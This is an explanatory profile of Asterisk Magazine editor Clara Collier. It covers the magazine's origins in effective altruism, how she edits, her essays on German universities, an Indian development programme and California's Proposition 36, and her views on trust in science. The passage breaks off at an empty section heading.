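# Clara Collier's essays and public commentary as editor of Asterisk Magazine

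## What kind of magazine did Clara Collier set out to make?

Clara Collier founded Asterisk, a quarterly print and online magazine, in 2022 and is its editor in chief. It publishes long essays, interviews and reviews on AI, science, economics, policy and culture. Collier also writes for it, contributing short editor's letters that introduce issues and longer essays. Before founding the magazine, she had wanted to be an intellectual historian of German academia in the 18th and early 19th centuries. She discussed this in the 2 October 2025 episode of *Complex Systems with Patrick McKenzie (patio11)*, a podcast hosted by a writer on finance and technology.

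The magazine came out of two overlapping communities. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Its members tend to focus on a few "cause areas", including global health, the treatment of farm animals, pandemics, and AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. The rationalist community is a network of blogs, forums and social circles, centred on the website LessWrong, whose members want to reason better and often worry about AI too. Collier told McKenzie that she was in the rationalist community when she started Asterisk. She announced the magazine on the EA Forum, EA's main discussion site.

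### The founding post

In *Introducing Asterisk*, posted on 26 May 2022, Collier (2022) announced a "quarterly magazine/journal of ideas from in and around Effective Altruism". She wanted committed effective altruists to find everything in it useful, or at least interesting, but her main audience was "the wider penumbra of people who care about improving the world" and who do not routinely read the EA Forum.

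A magazine that explains a movement's ideas to outsiders can easily turn into recruiting material. Collier tried to avoid this by focusing less on the topics effective altruists think about than on an "EA-ish" way of thinking, by which she meant finding new ideas, taking them seriously and investigating them rigorously while reasoning under uncertainty. A superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) might explain the reasoning behind a prediction, or a writer might investigate something that didn't quite make sense. She said the magazine was for "Bayes' theorem, acknowledging our uncertainty, weird hypotheticals, and well constructed sentences", and against "easy answers, lazy metaphors, and the end of life as we know it". Bayes' theorem is the rule in probability for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, and rationalists treat it as something of an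 emblem.

The post also listed twelve sample questions, which give a better idea of the plan than the creed does. Several are about things that ought to have gone differently. Why did oral rehydration therapy, which has a very simple mechanism, have to wait until the 1960s? What happened after the United States repealed net neutrality in 2018, and why were so many people wrong that this would end internet freedom? Collier thought the pessimists were probably right about lab-grown meat for people, but asked whether there was a niche for it anyway. She also wanted to know whether the typical American cow has a life worth living, and what people who work on biosafety now could learn from the Soviet and American biological weapons programmes. Only two of the twelve mention AI, one on its economic effects over the next five and ten years and one on what the evolution of human intelligence might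 reveal about it. Most of the subjects are standard effective altruist causes, as Collier said she expected most of the pieces to be. The clearest exception is net neutrality, which seems to have interested her because the prediction failed.

Collier ruled out, at least "right now", pure philosophy, movement evangelism, and "meta-EA and other inside baseball" (writing about effective altruism's own organisations and quarrels). She objected that the last lacked broad appeal, but granted that reports on the health of the community could be interesting.

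The magazine was still formally tied to the movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that runs the EA Forum, was its fiscal sponsor, an arrangement in which an established charity provides legal and administrative support to a project that has none of its own. CEA managed the salaries and benefits, and the job advertisement for the first full-time employee, a managing editor, appeared on its website. Collier wrote in May that Asterisk was nonetheless an independent organisation with "full editorial oversight". The first issue later included a critical review of a book by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, which is some evidence that she meant it.

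### What the first readers objected to

Commenters on the post were friendly, and most of their doubts were about the name. Asked why she had chosen it, Collier said she liked its associations with risk, with stars and "a bigger, stranger future", and with "a healthy dose of pedantry". She added that part of the mindset she hoped to illustrate was the urge to look into claims more deeply, and that people with that urge like footnotes. Another reader pointed out that an Asterisk Journal already existed. Collier was not too worried, because it was an undergraduate arts magazine at Yale and she had gone to Yale without ever hearing of it. A third reader objected that an asterisk beside a sporting record marks it as dubious, so people might take the title as a warning to distrust the contents. Someone else replied that this was not so far off, since the magazine planned to print speculative claims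 and label them as such.

A more serious objection concerned the first sample question, which asked whether there were plausible candidates for the next pandemic outside the usual suspects of flu, pox and coronaviruses. A commenter called JasperGeh warned that most effective altruists working on biosecurity would not want an answer to circulate widely. Such an answer could be an information hazard, the field's term for true information that helps someone do harm. Collier replied that she had consulted several people in biosecurity at different organisations. She agreed that the subject needed caution, but thought it "quite plausible to thread the needle" by discussing which natural pandemics to prepare for without giving bad actors ideas they could act on. She later edited the reply to say that she "currently" thought so. She did not explain how to tell a useful warning from a dangerous hint.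 The first issue included an interview with the biologist Kevin Esvelt on how to prevent the next pandemic.

When a reader asked about peer review, Collier said that Asterisk was "a popular magazine, not a scientific journal", and that she would select the pieces herself, consulting coworkers and experts where appropriate. Two other people asked how a magazine for outsiders would find any. Collier did not answer them in the thread, but in January 2023 Erin Braid commented that she had just received the printed first issue and had ordered copies for her parents and parents-in-law. Braid described her parents as smart and curious, subscribers to several paper newspapers, and not very technical or very online, which is close to the reader Collier had described. Her comment is weak evidence that the magazine could find outsiders, since it concerns one family and an insider ordered the copies.

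### A description that kept changing

The first issue came out on 21 November 2022. In *Announcing the first issue of Asterisk*, Collier (2022) described the magazine as a quarterly devoted to "clear writing and clear thinking about things that matter", with occasional room for whatever the editors found interesting. The description no longer included the words "in and around Effective Altruism". The creed still appeared on the page for Asterisk's *Inaugural Issue*, with one change, from "weird hypotheticals" to "wild imaginations".

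Collier gave no reason for leaving out the name, but the change may reflect a different audience. In May she was asking effective altruists for pitches and job applications, and in November she was presenting a finished product to anyone who might read it, though she used the new wording on the EA Forum too. Scandal seems a less likely reason. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was among the movement's largest donors, had collapsed earlier that month, and Collier alluded to it in the announcement, inviting readers who were sick of "FTXcourse" to distract themselves with the magazine. But the collapse came only about two weeks before the launch, by which time most of the issue must have been finished.

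The magazine's contents had changed much less than its label. The founding post had mentioned a superforecaster, and one, Jared Leibowich, modelled the end of the American monkeypox outbreak. Stuart Ritchie wrote an article based on the sample question about the replication crisis, the discovery that many published scientific findings do not hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. Other pieces covered why some countries stay poor, nuclear targeting and the history of abolitionism, and there was a short story about genetically engineered livestock. Readers on the forum easily recognised what kind of magazine it was. One called it "like Works in Progress but for EA". Works in Progress is a magazine of the related progress studies movement, which is concerned with the causes of scientific and economic advance.

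Later descriptions of the magazine moved further from effective altruism. An undated profile on a funding website, Manifund's *Asterisk Magazine*, keeps the creed and promises "smart, thoughtful, scope-sensitive writing". Scope sensitivity, which means caring about a problem in proportion to its size, is an effective altruist idea even without the name. By November 2025 the magazine was advertising for a managing editor, and Asterisk's *Careers* gives its main purpose as putting "the scene and subcultures of America's West Coast" in conversation with each other and with everybody else. It lists effective altruism, rationalism and Abundance (a political current that wants to make it easier to build things) as parts of the Bay Area scene that a candidate should ideally know. Asterisk's *About*, in the version online by October 2026, introduces "the little magazine of the San Francisco Bay Area".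 It no longer mentions effective altruism or Bayes' theorem, but it keeps the footnotes and the pedantry ("pedantic, and proud of it").

These later texts are unsigned, so they are evidence about the magazine and only indirectly about Collier. The magazine's legal status has changed in the same direction as its wording. Its publisher is now a nonprofit called Obelus, Inc., named after the dagger mark that printers use for a second footnote. Its funding comes from donors, subscriptions and a grant from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), a large funder of effective altruist causes. According to the About page, the magazine has full editorial independence and discloses these ties in any story that mentions a funder.

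### The account she gave in 2025

When McKenzie asked her what Asterisk was, Collier told a different founding story. Around 2022, she said, much of the long-form writing she read was science or policy journalism that tried to "synthesize an expert consensus without showcasing the intellectual work" behind it. She called this work very valuable and thought people could do it extremely well. But it tells readers what experts conclude while giving them little basis for judging how well supported the conclusion is. The blogs she was reading were far more open about how they pieced together a complicated story, and she found them more vital for that reason, but they lacked much of the rigour of traditional publications. Asterisk was supposed to combine the openness of the blogs with that rigour.

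She gave this account three years later, and it does not match the founding post very closely. In May 2022 she presented the magazine as a way to show outsiders what one community does best. She told McKenzie that it began with a fault in journalism, along with a worry left over from the COVID pandemic about when laypeople should trust experts, and her explanation left out effective altruism. She probably tidied the story in hindsight, but parts of it date from the founding. The original post includes the forecaster who shows the reasoning behind a prediction and the request for fact-checkers, and she made her remark about footnotes the next day. The first issue also mixed the two kinds of writer she would later describe, with the blogger Scott Alexander asking whether wine expertise is fake and the veteran journalist Fred Kaplan writing on nuclear escalation.

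Asterisk has also kept to the idea more than to the label. Its current contributor guide, *So You Want to Write for Asterisk*, asks for "essays" rather than "articles". The guide's stated inspiration is the kind of blog post in which someone starts with a very specific question and explains how they worked out the answer. The editors turn down news articles and trend reports.

### How she edits

Collier told McKenzie that an issue has 120 pages and that the printer needs to know in advance what will fill them. A typical piece is about 4,000 words. If one runs to twice that, she has to cut or drop another, which also disrupts the editing schedule and online publication. She considers two months from commission to publication good, but would like more time. At the time of the interview, one issue was a couple of weeks from going to press, and she was already soliciting pieces for the next.

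Collier starts early because she can't predict how much editing the drafts will need. Some can go straight to the fact-checkers, while others need up to four rounds of editing first. Fact-checking then takes a lot of time, and copy editing somewhat less. She finds it hard to hire for either because people with that much attention to detail can earn more elsewhere.

Collier says her editing follows advice she was once given, that problems are easier to diagnose than solutions. She can always tell when she is reacting badly to a passage, but not necessarily how to fix it. So in the early rounds she prefers to tell the author that a passage doesn't make sense to her or that her eyes are glazing over, and let the author look for a fix. If the author is stumped, they work it out together. Line edits at that stage would be wasted, because the lines are going to change. She also pictures the Asterisk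 reader when deciding what a piece must explain, what it can take for granted and which counterarguments it has to address.

Collier thinks even copy editing involves judgement. Her example was an early article on China's semiconductor industry, presumably the one by Karson Elmgren in the first issue. Its author wanted each Chinese name in the Latin alphabet and then in characters, so that a reader of Chinese could look the person up. The magazine had to decide how to treat Morris Chang, the founder of the chipmaker TSMC, who goes by an English first name, and a Chinese Canadian professor who puts the surname last, when nearly everyone else in the article puts it first. Collier admitted that she sounded "like an insane pedant", but her point was that such decisions determine whether a reader can check up on the people in the story. This reflects the founding post's concern with investigating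 claims.

Collier told McKenzie, "I think a magazine is really an extension of the editor's taste." She and Jake Eaton, her co-editor at the time, argued constantly about how much of a writer's voice to preserve, and they felt "pretty free" to change sentences that sounded bad to them. She likes to build an issue around whatever preoccupies her, because she will be thinking about it anyway. The issue she was preparing at the time was about science because she was worried about scientific institutions. She had published her essay on the origins of the research university a few months earlier, and said she was always fighting the instinct "to make everything a history issue".

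It is therefore reasonable to look for Collier's views in the magazine, within limits. Eaton shared the editing and the arguments over taste, and according to the 2025 advertisement for managing editor, a job Angela Chen now has, the new hire could "heavily shape the feel and direction" of Asterisk. Collier also has not built the magazine around her own personality. She thinks the current media economy favours prolific bloggers with a distinctive voice, whose readers form a one-sided attachment to them, and she often wonders whether she and Eaton could become characters in the magazine in that way. They did little of this because it suited neither of them.

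Collier sees an advantage in the slowness of print, though it is partly a handicap. A quarterly "can never be totally current", she said, but it can't be "too captured" either. Since a piece she commissions today will reach readers months later, she has to look for subjects that will outlast the week's news. Twitter works against this, but she needs it to know what people are talking about and to get the magazine noticed. It makes her sad, and she uses blocking software that allows her 15 minutes a day. Her argument for slowness is good for subjects like the history of abolitionism or the economics of growth, but weaker for AI, where a few months can make an article out of date. The magazine has since started a blog, Dagger, for pieces that are shorter and timelier than the ones in print.

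## What does she argue in her long essays?

Collier told McKenzie that the history of German universities was her "hobby horse" and that she had long wanted to write about it. She was already researching the piece when she mentioned it to some people in progress studies who study scientific institutions professionally. They were surprised that the research university came from Germany, which made her keener to explain it. She has also written long pieces on a rural development programme in 1950s India and a Californian sentencing law.

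### How universities came to do research

In *The Origin of the Research University*, her essay for issue 10, Collier asks why research ended up in universities. In 1800 an informed person would have expected it to happen in academies such as the Royal Society in London or the Académie des sciences in Paris. Universities existed to teach, and their faculties of theology, law and medicine produced priests, lawyers and doctors. Everything else, from poetry to physics, belonged to a fourth faculty, which the Germans called philosophy. It had the least prestige and the worst-paid professors. Universities paid professors only to lecture, so those who did research did it in their own time, and the best of them increasingly left for jobs elsewhere.

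German universities were in especially poor shape. Chairs went to professors' sons and sons-in-law, and a professor of poetry who wanted a raise might get a second chair in mathematics. By Collier's figures, enrolment fell from 4,400 in 1720 to below 3,000 by 1800, while the population of the German states doubled. Almost everyone wanted reform, but few wanted free inquiry. Enlightenment critics held up the factory as an ideal for universities. The officials in charge practised cameralism, the German science of public administration, and wanted competent civil servants and rich students who would spend money locally.

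The University of Göttingen, which George II set up in the 1730s in his German territory of Hanover, served those aims. Its sponsor, the Hanoverian minister Gerlach Adolph von Münchhausen, insisted that professors publish but cared little what. Textbooks were acceptable, but articles in widely read journals were better because they made the professors famous, which attracted students. One professor calculated that the state could expect a profit of 300 thalers per student. Prussia began requiring publications for professorships in 1749, though they didn't have to be in the subject the professor taught.

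Collier argues that universities rewarded publication long before they asked for research, and that the reward had to exist before research could. She thinks people have the order backwards when they complain that academics once did real research and now have to pad their CVs. Much of what the reward produced at the time was showing off. One popular genre consisted of learned treatises about other academics, including those who had died of studying too much. Such work could be original, but it did not meet the definition of research she takes from the historian William Clark, for whom works of research build on one another and "add up to something positive".

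In seminars, scholars learned to do research that contributed to a larger body of knowledge. Göttingen opened one in classical philology (the study of Greek and Latin texts) in 1738 to train schoolteachers. After Christian Gottlob Heyne took it over in 1763, his students had to write essays and defend them against each other's criticism, instead of just listening to a lecture as in an ordinary class. Friedrich August Wolf, who had studied at Göttingen, ran a similar seminar at Halle. He tried to keep theology students out because he wanted to train philologists. He divided the study of antiquity into 24 branches, so that even a paper on one rare coin would contribute to a picture of the whole ancient world.

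The idea behind Wolf's scheme came from Immanuel Kant. Kant held that knowledge counts as *Wissenschaft*, usually translated as "science" or "systematic knowledge", only when principles organise it into a whole. He also wanted the philosophy faculty to be independent of both the government and the professional faculties. The philosophers and poets who gathered at Jena around 1800 went further and made *Wissenschaft* the purpose of the university. They despised the Enlightenment's talk of usefulness. Johann Gottlieb Fichte thought a university existed to develop the capacity to learn, which he saw as also the capacity to discover. Professors therefore had to do research, mainly so that students could watch them do it. Friedrich Schleiermacher still expected most research to come from the academies.

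Collier thinks little of this would have happened without Napoleon. His wars closed half the German universities within a few years, and Prussia lost Halle in 1806. Wilhelm von Humboldt, who briefly ran Prussian education in 1809 and 1810, combined the Romantics' ideas with the Göttingen model in a plan for a new university in Berlin. In his letter to the king, he wrote less about academic freedom than about cost savings and national pride. The university opened in 1810 and looked much like Göttingen on paper, but Fichte, as its rector, required doctoral candidates to write their own dissertations based on original research. Earlier candidates had usually defended theses written by their professors. Almost all the early doctorates were in classical philology, because no other field yet trained students to do original work.

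Other fields then set up seminars and institutes. As more candidates sought professorships, faculties and ministries raised their standards and asked for more publications. By the middle of the century, professors worked in separate disciplines, published in specialist journals and won promotion through research. The Romantics would have disliked much of this, because they wanted knowledge to be unified and preferred conversation to print.

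Collier concludes that nobody planned the research university and that it could easily not have happened. It took the officials' push for merit, the Romantics' love of learning, and the old-fashioned professors who blocked reform for a century and so kept the universities from becoming professional schools, as France's did. In her view, its achievement was to let people who were not geniuses add to human knowledge. An academy of eminent scholars has no way to produce the next generation of them.

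She made the same point more sharply to McKenzie. She said that people in the progress world like to celebrate the lone scientists of the Enlightenment. She admires them too, but "we just underestimate the importance of bureaucracy as a force multiplier". Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier, two founders of modern chemistry, could teach themselves because they had genius and money, but in 19th-century Germany a bright but fairly ordinary middle-class young man could learn chemistry, get access to a laboratory, and build a career on what he found there.

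### How well the argument holds up

The essay has some factual errors. Collier says that Copernicus began his career as a university professor, but he never held a chair. She dates the recruitment of the Jena circle to around 1798, but Friedrich Schiller arrived in 1789 and Fichte in 1794, and Schleiermacher never taught there. The Romantic episode was therefore longer and more scattered than she suggests. These errors do little to weaken her main argument, which depends more on Göttingen and Berlin.

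A bigger problem is the step from classics to the sciences, which she covers in a few sentences. Her evidence that seminars taught students to do original work comes almost entirely from philology, but her favourite example of an ordinary person's research career is in chemistry. Germany's best-known school of chemistry was Justus von Liebig's laboratory at Giessen. Liebig had learned laboratory research in Paris under Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac, and many of his early students were training to be pharmacists. The philology seminar may have made it easier for universities to accept such a laboratory, but Liebig did not need it as a model.

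France is also a harder case for her argument than she allows. It replaced its universities with specialised schools. The École Polytechnique, one of these schools, taught Siméon Denis Poisson, Augustin Fresnel and Sadi Carnot, who were among the leading physicists of their time. So a country could train researchers without research universities. Collier's best reply is that France did not keep its lead. She notes that Louis Pasteur was still doing experiments in an attic in 1868, and she told McKenzie that German biology professors had state-funded laboratories by then.

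The historian Emily Levine gives the Americans more credit than Collier does. In *Allies and Rivals* (2021), Levine describes the modern research university as a hybrid that Americans made by joining the German PhD to the English college, while German and American academics competed and borrowed from each other. Collier writes that the Americans lead today mostly because they copied the Germans. That fits graduate education, the part she discusses in detail, but leaves out the undergraduate college and the changes Americans made to the German model. Collier came closer to Levine's view in the interview, where she said that German universities kept pure and applied research apart "basically for class reasons" and that the Americans' willingness to teach science and engineering in one place helped them overtake the Germans.

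Ben Reinhardt, who runs the nonprofit research organisation Speculative Technologies, argues in *Unbundling the University* that universities have taken on too many jobs, and that early work on new technologies in particular needs its own institutions because academic careers reward papers. His conclusion seems at first to conflict with Collier's, but her history gives him some support. If the link between publishing and promotion began as a way of attracting rich students to Hanover, there is no reason to expect it to suit every kind of research. Germany began to separate research from teaching in 1911, when it founded the Kaiser Wilhelm Society to run research institutes with no undergraduates.

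But her history should also worry him. The academies lost out because they could not train their own successors, and a new institute that hires people with doctorates depends on universities for its staff. She told McKenzie that universities are clearly not the only institutions that produce knowledge, but called them the backbone of the system because they pass on a research culture and make it a career. That is a good reason to keep training and research together somewhere, but it doesn't show that most research should happen there. The system's accidental origin is also no evidence that it is the best one available.

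### A successful pilot in India

Collier's essay for issue 8, *The Biggest Community Development Program You've Never Heard Of*, is about India's Community Development Program, which failed to scale after its pilot. The introduction to the essay in Asterisk's *Communities* describes the pilot as a "resounding success" and one of the first broad development schemes in which villagers took part on a large scale, and raises the question of why the programme's later expansion failed.

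The pilot took place in Etawah, a district of Uttar Pradesh in northern India. The American architect Albert Mayer began planning it in 1946, and work in the villages started in 1948. The project's carefully chosen staff worked as a team on all of a village's problems, whereas government departments normally each ran a separate scheme. India launched a national programme in 1952, with American support.

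The EA Forum's repost of the Asterisk issue includes a one-sentence summary of each piece, generated by the AI model GPT-4o. According to the summary of Collier's essay, an expanding programme needs more than good methods. It also needs a strong institutional culture, dedicated leaders, and a way to prevent elite capture, in which richer and better-connected villagers take most of the benefits. Collier did not write the summary, so it is only a rough guide to her argument.

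That explanation is close to the one historians of the programme give. Gerald Sussman, who interviewed Indian and American participants for a book on it, also contrasts the success at Etawah with the organisational, political and logistical problems of the national version. Better staff could not have solved the political problems. Critics wanted India to give up the total development of villages and concentrate on growing more grain quickly, and the community development ministry clashed with the Ministry of Food and Agriculture, which absorbed it in 1966. The programme was also led by a bureaucracy even though it tried to build participation from below, as Kumar (2025) points out in *Development through People's Participation*.

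The strongest challenge is to the premise that the pilot succeeded. In *Village Models*, the historian Nicole Sackley shows that Etawah became a model for American policymakers and international organisations, and that Indians and Americans together erased its international origins and rewrote its story. People promoting a model have reasons to make the original look good. Success also depends on what the pilot was for. Ramaswamy (2023), in *Making a Self-Reliant Citizen*, treats it as an experiment in turning villagers into modern citizens, which is hard to measure by wheat yields. Even if Etawah's gains were real, a project with hand-picked staff and the prime minister's attention will usually do better than its copies, so part of the "failure to scale" may only reflect how unusual the pilot was.

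### Against Proposition 36

The third piece, the most openly political, was a guest post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, published shortly before California voted on 5 November 2024. *Prop 36*, an entry in an index to the blog, lists three posts from between 22 October and 4 November that mention the measure, and quotes one on a disagreement over it.

In *The Case Against California Proposition 36*, Collier denied that voters faced a trade-off between crime and imprisonment, because she thought the measure would imprison many people without reducing crime. California's prisons had been built for 85,000 people and at their peak held 165,000. In 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled that the overcrowding was unconstitutional, and the state moved responsibility for low-level offenders to the counties. In 2014 voters passed Proposition 47, which reduced simple drug possession and thefts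 of less than $950 from felonies to misdemeanours. Together the changes cut the prison and jail population by 55,000. Proposition 36 partly reversed Proposition 47. Its supporters blamed the earlier measure for more drug use and shoplifting, and wanted longer sentences.

She argued that overdose deaths in California rose from about 2017 because fentanyl, an extremely strong opioid, had reached the state. Fentanyl had the same effect across the country, and California's death rate was only the 35th highest among the states. She found no sign that states with tougher possession laws were doing better, though she admitted that states' sentencing rules are hard to compare.

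The measure also created a "treatment-mandated felony", which let offenders avoid prison by completing treatment. Collier didn't object to the idea, but asked where the treatment would come from. The measure set aside no money for new places, and 23 of California's 58 counties had no residential addiction treatment at all. San Francisco had 690 residential treatment beds and more than 8,000 homeless people who needed treatment. Many private centres refused people with criminal records or on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Proposition 36 would also take money away from treatment, because it would reduce the state's savings from lower prison spending, which had to go to services that included treatment.

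For theft, she relied on a study by the Public Policy Institute of California, a nonpartisan think tank. Its researchers compared California with a "synthetic control", a mix of other states chosen to resemble it, and also compared counties with each other. Shoplifting rose only slightly, if at all, after Proposition 47 and was back at its 2010 level by 2016. The later wave began in the summer of 2021. Car break-ins did rise after the reform, but San Francisco's had since fallen by 60%, which she credited to a police operation against the most prolific offenders. She wanted more police and more operations of that kind.

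The section on treatment places is the best part of the post because it judges the measure by its own goals. It also makes a prediction that people can check by counting how many defendants ask for treatment and how many get a place. Her claim that there was no trade-off is much weaker, and her own evidence on car break-ins counts against it. If lighter sentences led to more break-ins, then sentencing affects at least some crime. Better policing may be a cheaper remedy, but that only bears on which policy to choose.

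Collier also left out that the new felonies for drug possession and petty theft applied mainly to people with two or more earlier convictions for similar crimes. Most of her argument is about deterrence, and she may well be right that addicts don't think about sentence lengths. But prison also stops people from shoplifting while they are in it. She believed that a small number of offenders commit most crimes. If so, locking up repeat offenders could prevent a fair amount of theft, whether or not that is worth the $132,000 a year she said each prisoner costs.

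Some supporters of longer sentences agreed that the real problem was that police rarely caught shoplifters, but said the change would persuade officers that it was worth trying. Collier called this argument "cruel, backwards" and, if true, a damning judgement on the police. The argument could still be true, and she offered no evidence that officers would not respond this way.

The measure passed with about 68% of the vote. In *How Proposition 36 convinced Californians to vote against their political views* (2024), Michelle Parris counted the result among several setbacks for criminal justice reform that week. Parris directs the California office of the Vera Institute of Justice, which campaigns against mass imprisonment. The vote shows that Collier's side lost the public argument, but it isn't evidence of whether she was right about crime.

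In the German and Californian pieces, Collier looks at what an idea needs to work. The Romantics' ideal of the scholar lasted because universities gave people training and jobs, and mandatory treatment can't work without beds. The summary of the Indian essay suggests she is similarly concerned with staff and leadership there. She is less consistent about how far anyone can plan such things. In the university essay, people pursuing other aims over a century end up creating a good institution, and almost none of them get what they wanted. In the post on Proposition 36, she says that "we know the answer" and that the hard part is paying for it and getting 58 counties to carry it out.

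## How far does she think a non-scientist should trust science?

*Justified True Belief*, Collier's editor's letter for the science issue (issue 13), begins with an article she spent six months trying and failing to commission. She eventually realised that she wanted to know how far she should trust science, "not someone, or the American public, but me, myself". She decided that nobody could answer this in a form her readers would find interesting.

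The letter's title is the traditional philosophical definition of knowledge. Philosophy Now's *How Do You Know* explains that, under this definition, a true belief held through luck doesn't count as knowledge. The title suits Collier's problem, which is partly what to make of amateurs who turned out to be right. Some of her friends built their own models of COVID, and she says the advice based on these was more accurate than that of public health authorities in the first few months of the pandemic. People who oppose vaccines are a few steps further along the same social network. Collier is well educated but not technical, and she skims most of the maths in scientific papers, which makes her "just smart enough to be dangerous". She therefore keeps "a healthy fear of doing my own research".

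She concedes that her own habits of belief may not be the most important issue. The political attack on scientific institutions frightens her, because they may never recover and she counts the scientific system among the great achievements of civilisation. She writes that in the end "it is nearly always right."

But people have to make decisions before science settles a question, when there may be no consensus or a mistaken one. They also need to protect scientific institutions, which sometimes means holding them to account. Collier concludes that everyone, scientist or not, has to try to understand the world a bit more clearly, and says that helping them do so "always has been" Asterisk's mission. She doesn't think the issue's essays fully solve the problem, and apologises for that.

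### COVID and her own circle

Collier was harder on herself in the second half of her interview with McKenzie, published while she was preparing the issue. When her smart friends say the experts are wrong, she is inclined to trust them, but when opponents of vaccines say so, she thinks they are "looney tunes". She wondered whether that was responsible. Citing evidence doesn't settle the question of whom to trust, because both she and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, cite academic papers. Sometimes she can't even tell whether there is a consensus. She was sure only that nobody can do their own research on every technical question in modern life, and that trying can be "personally catastrophic".

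McKenzie had fewer doubts. In a note on the transcript, he wrote that people could get their information from the CDC, the main US public health agency, or from the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, and that he hoped they chose Mowshowitz. Collier claimed only that her friends "got some things right", and even this is hard to check because she named no models or predictions.

### Communicators who claim too much

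Collier told McKenzie that trust in science had fallen for many reasons and over a long time, but that "a big part of it is science communication running ahead of the evidence base". She took two examples from the history of industry-backed attacks on science, which Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway cover in *Merchants of Doubt*. The evidence that smoking causes cancer was solid, so spreading doubt about it was irresponsible, but the evidence for nuclear winter, the theory that a nuclear war would drastically cool the climate, was much shakier. She thinks communicators deliberately exaggerated their certainty about nuclear winter, and that their opponents could then call them liars "because they kind of were".

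Her present-day example was extreme weather. She has no doubt that climate change is real, but considers its link to particular disasters much less certain. Her family lives in Pacific Palisades, the Los Angeles neighbourhood that burned in January 2025, and she thought the case for blaming climate change was "pretty weak", though she said she was no expert and would like to hear if she was wrong. World Weather Attribution, a group that studies how warming affects individual disasters, estimated that it made such fire weather about 35% more likely, with wide uncertainty. That fits her point that Southern California burns for many reasons, but is hard to reconcile with her conclusion that the fire was probably "not a result of climate change".

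McKenzie put more of the blame on scientists. He brought up an email in which the climatologist Phil Jones promised to keep two papers out of a report by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Collier replied that climate scientists had been under politically motivated attack. She thought they mostly weren't lying, and blamed a "cottage industry" of communicators who amplify one side of the story.

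*Merchants of Certainty*, by Alex Trembath in Asterisk's science issue, makes a similar argument at greater length. Trembath thinks uncertainty about the climate was always a good enough reason to act, and that campaigners did harm when they instead set hard deadlines and blamed climate change for individual disasters. He cites an Indian heatwave that, according to one study, climate change had made 30 times more likely but only about one degree hotter. Trembath can overstate things too. He writes that the IPCC's latest assessment found no major global shift in hurricanes, but that assessment concluded that the share of tropical cyclones in the strongest categories had likely grown over four decades. Collier told McKenzie that she often prints pieces she disagrees with, so she may not agree with the details of Trembath's argument.

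As a remedy, she thinks people "should just tell the truth". She called this naive and almost wanted McKenzie to argue her out of it. As an editor, she won't print a piece that pushes readers towards a conclusion its evidence can't support. She said some people are morons, but "pretty rational morons" who react badly when someone deliberately misleads them. She admitted that her magazine reaches a small audience that already cares about truth, and that she had no great solution for the wider public.

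### Vaccines and the history of medicine

McKenzie suggested that institutions could earn trust by delivering results. Collier answered that the COVID vaccines were a "huge, huge win" but had done less to repair trust than she had hoped. Officials had contradicted themselves in public or tried to cover up information, and people reasonably concluded that those officials might be lying about other things too. She thought whether a success builds trust depends on the media.

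McKenzie also blamed policy. He said governments should have lifted restrictions as vaccination rose, but instead people lost their jobs for refusing the vaccine. He thought talk of "vaccine hesitancy" let officials blame the public for their own failure to distribute doses. He also accused the White House of pressing social media companies to suppress true information about side effects. Collier did not endorse these charges, though she expected the country to be "paying for this for a generation".

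She was more interested in why a sensible person might refuse something useful. People who don't understand a system and have had bad experiences with similar ones may reasonably want nothing to do with it. One of her housemates, a former supermarket cashier, had seen mothers weep at the checkout because WIC, the federal food programme for new mothers and small children, covered plain yogurt but not the strawberry yogurt their toddlers liked. Britons, she said, love the National Health Service because nurses treat them with respect and they don't get baffling bills. That example is weaker than she thinks, since only 21% of respondents to the 2024 British Social Attitudes survey were satisfied with the service, the lowest figure on record.

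American data partly support her. Rozansky (2026) reports in *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* that Americans still trust the people who treat them but have lost confidence in health institutions since the start of President Trump's second term. Good everyday dealings with a doctor may therefore build trust in that doctor without building much trust in the agencies that advise doctors.

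Collier also discussed how medicine first won public trust, a history she said she was only starting to read. Early vaccines were dangerous, and some of the alarming information about them was true. She guessed that until about 1880, and arguably until antibiotics, going to a doctor was no better than a home remedy and probably worse. A 1910 Sears catalogue offered medicines containing arsenic and cocaine, and an electric belt that was supposed to cure prostate cancer. Doctors nonetheless built trusted institutions, though they never got rid of quacks. She thought they had faced a harder task than doctors do today. But by her own account they won trust just as medicine began to work, which supports McKenzie's view that results matter.

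### Has trust in science collapsed?

Collier spoke to McKenzie of a "collapse of institutional trust in the sciences". In the letter, she made a claim closer to the evidence, that Americans trust science less than they used to but "the extent of the decline is often exaggerated".

Pew Research Center asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists "to act in the best interests of the public". The table gives selected results from its *American Trends Panel Wave 182* (2026).

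| Survey | A great deal | A fair amount |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 21% | 55% |
| January 2019 | 35% | 51% |
| April 2020 | 39% | 48% |
| September–October 2023 | 23% | 50% |
| October 2025 | 28% | 49% |

The size of the decline depends on the starting year. Combined confidence fell from 87% in April 2020 to 77% in October 2025, but it had been only 76% in 2016. In a 2025 executive order, Trump correctly said that confidence in scientists had "fallen significantly" over five years, but that period began around the pandemic peak.

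Trust has also been fairly steady over the longer term. *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026) reports that the share of Americans with at least some confidence in the scientific community has stayed above 80% since the General Social Survey began asking in 1973, though the share with "a great deal" dropped sharply in 2022. Verasight's *How much trust people place in science and scientists* reports a lower figure for a blunter question. In May 2026, 68% of 1,000 adults agreed at least somewhat with the statement "I trust science and scientists", and 14% disagreed.

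Some falls in trust were steeper than these averages show. Republicans' confidence in scientists dropped from 85% to 65% between 2020 and 2025, while Democrats' hardly moved. Trust in the CDC's health recommendations fell from 77% in spring 2025 to 50% a year later, according to *One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation. That poll was taken after Collier's interview and after a change of leadership at the federal health agencies. Sixty-eight percent of respondents agreed that agency leaders' personal beliefs had influenced recommendations too much. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans More Confident in Career Scientists at U.S. Health Agencies Than Leaders*, based on a February 2026 survey, found that the public had significantly more confidence in the agencies' career staff than in their leaders.

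### Did overclaiming cause the decline?

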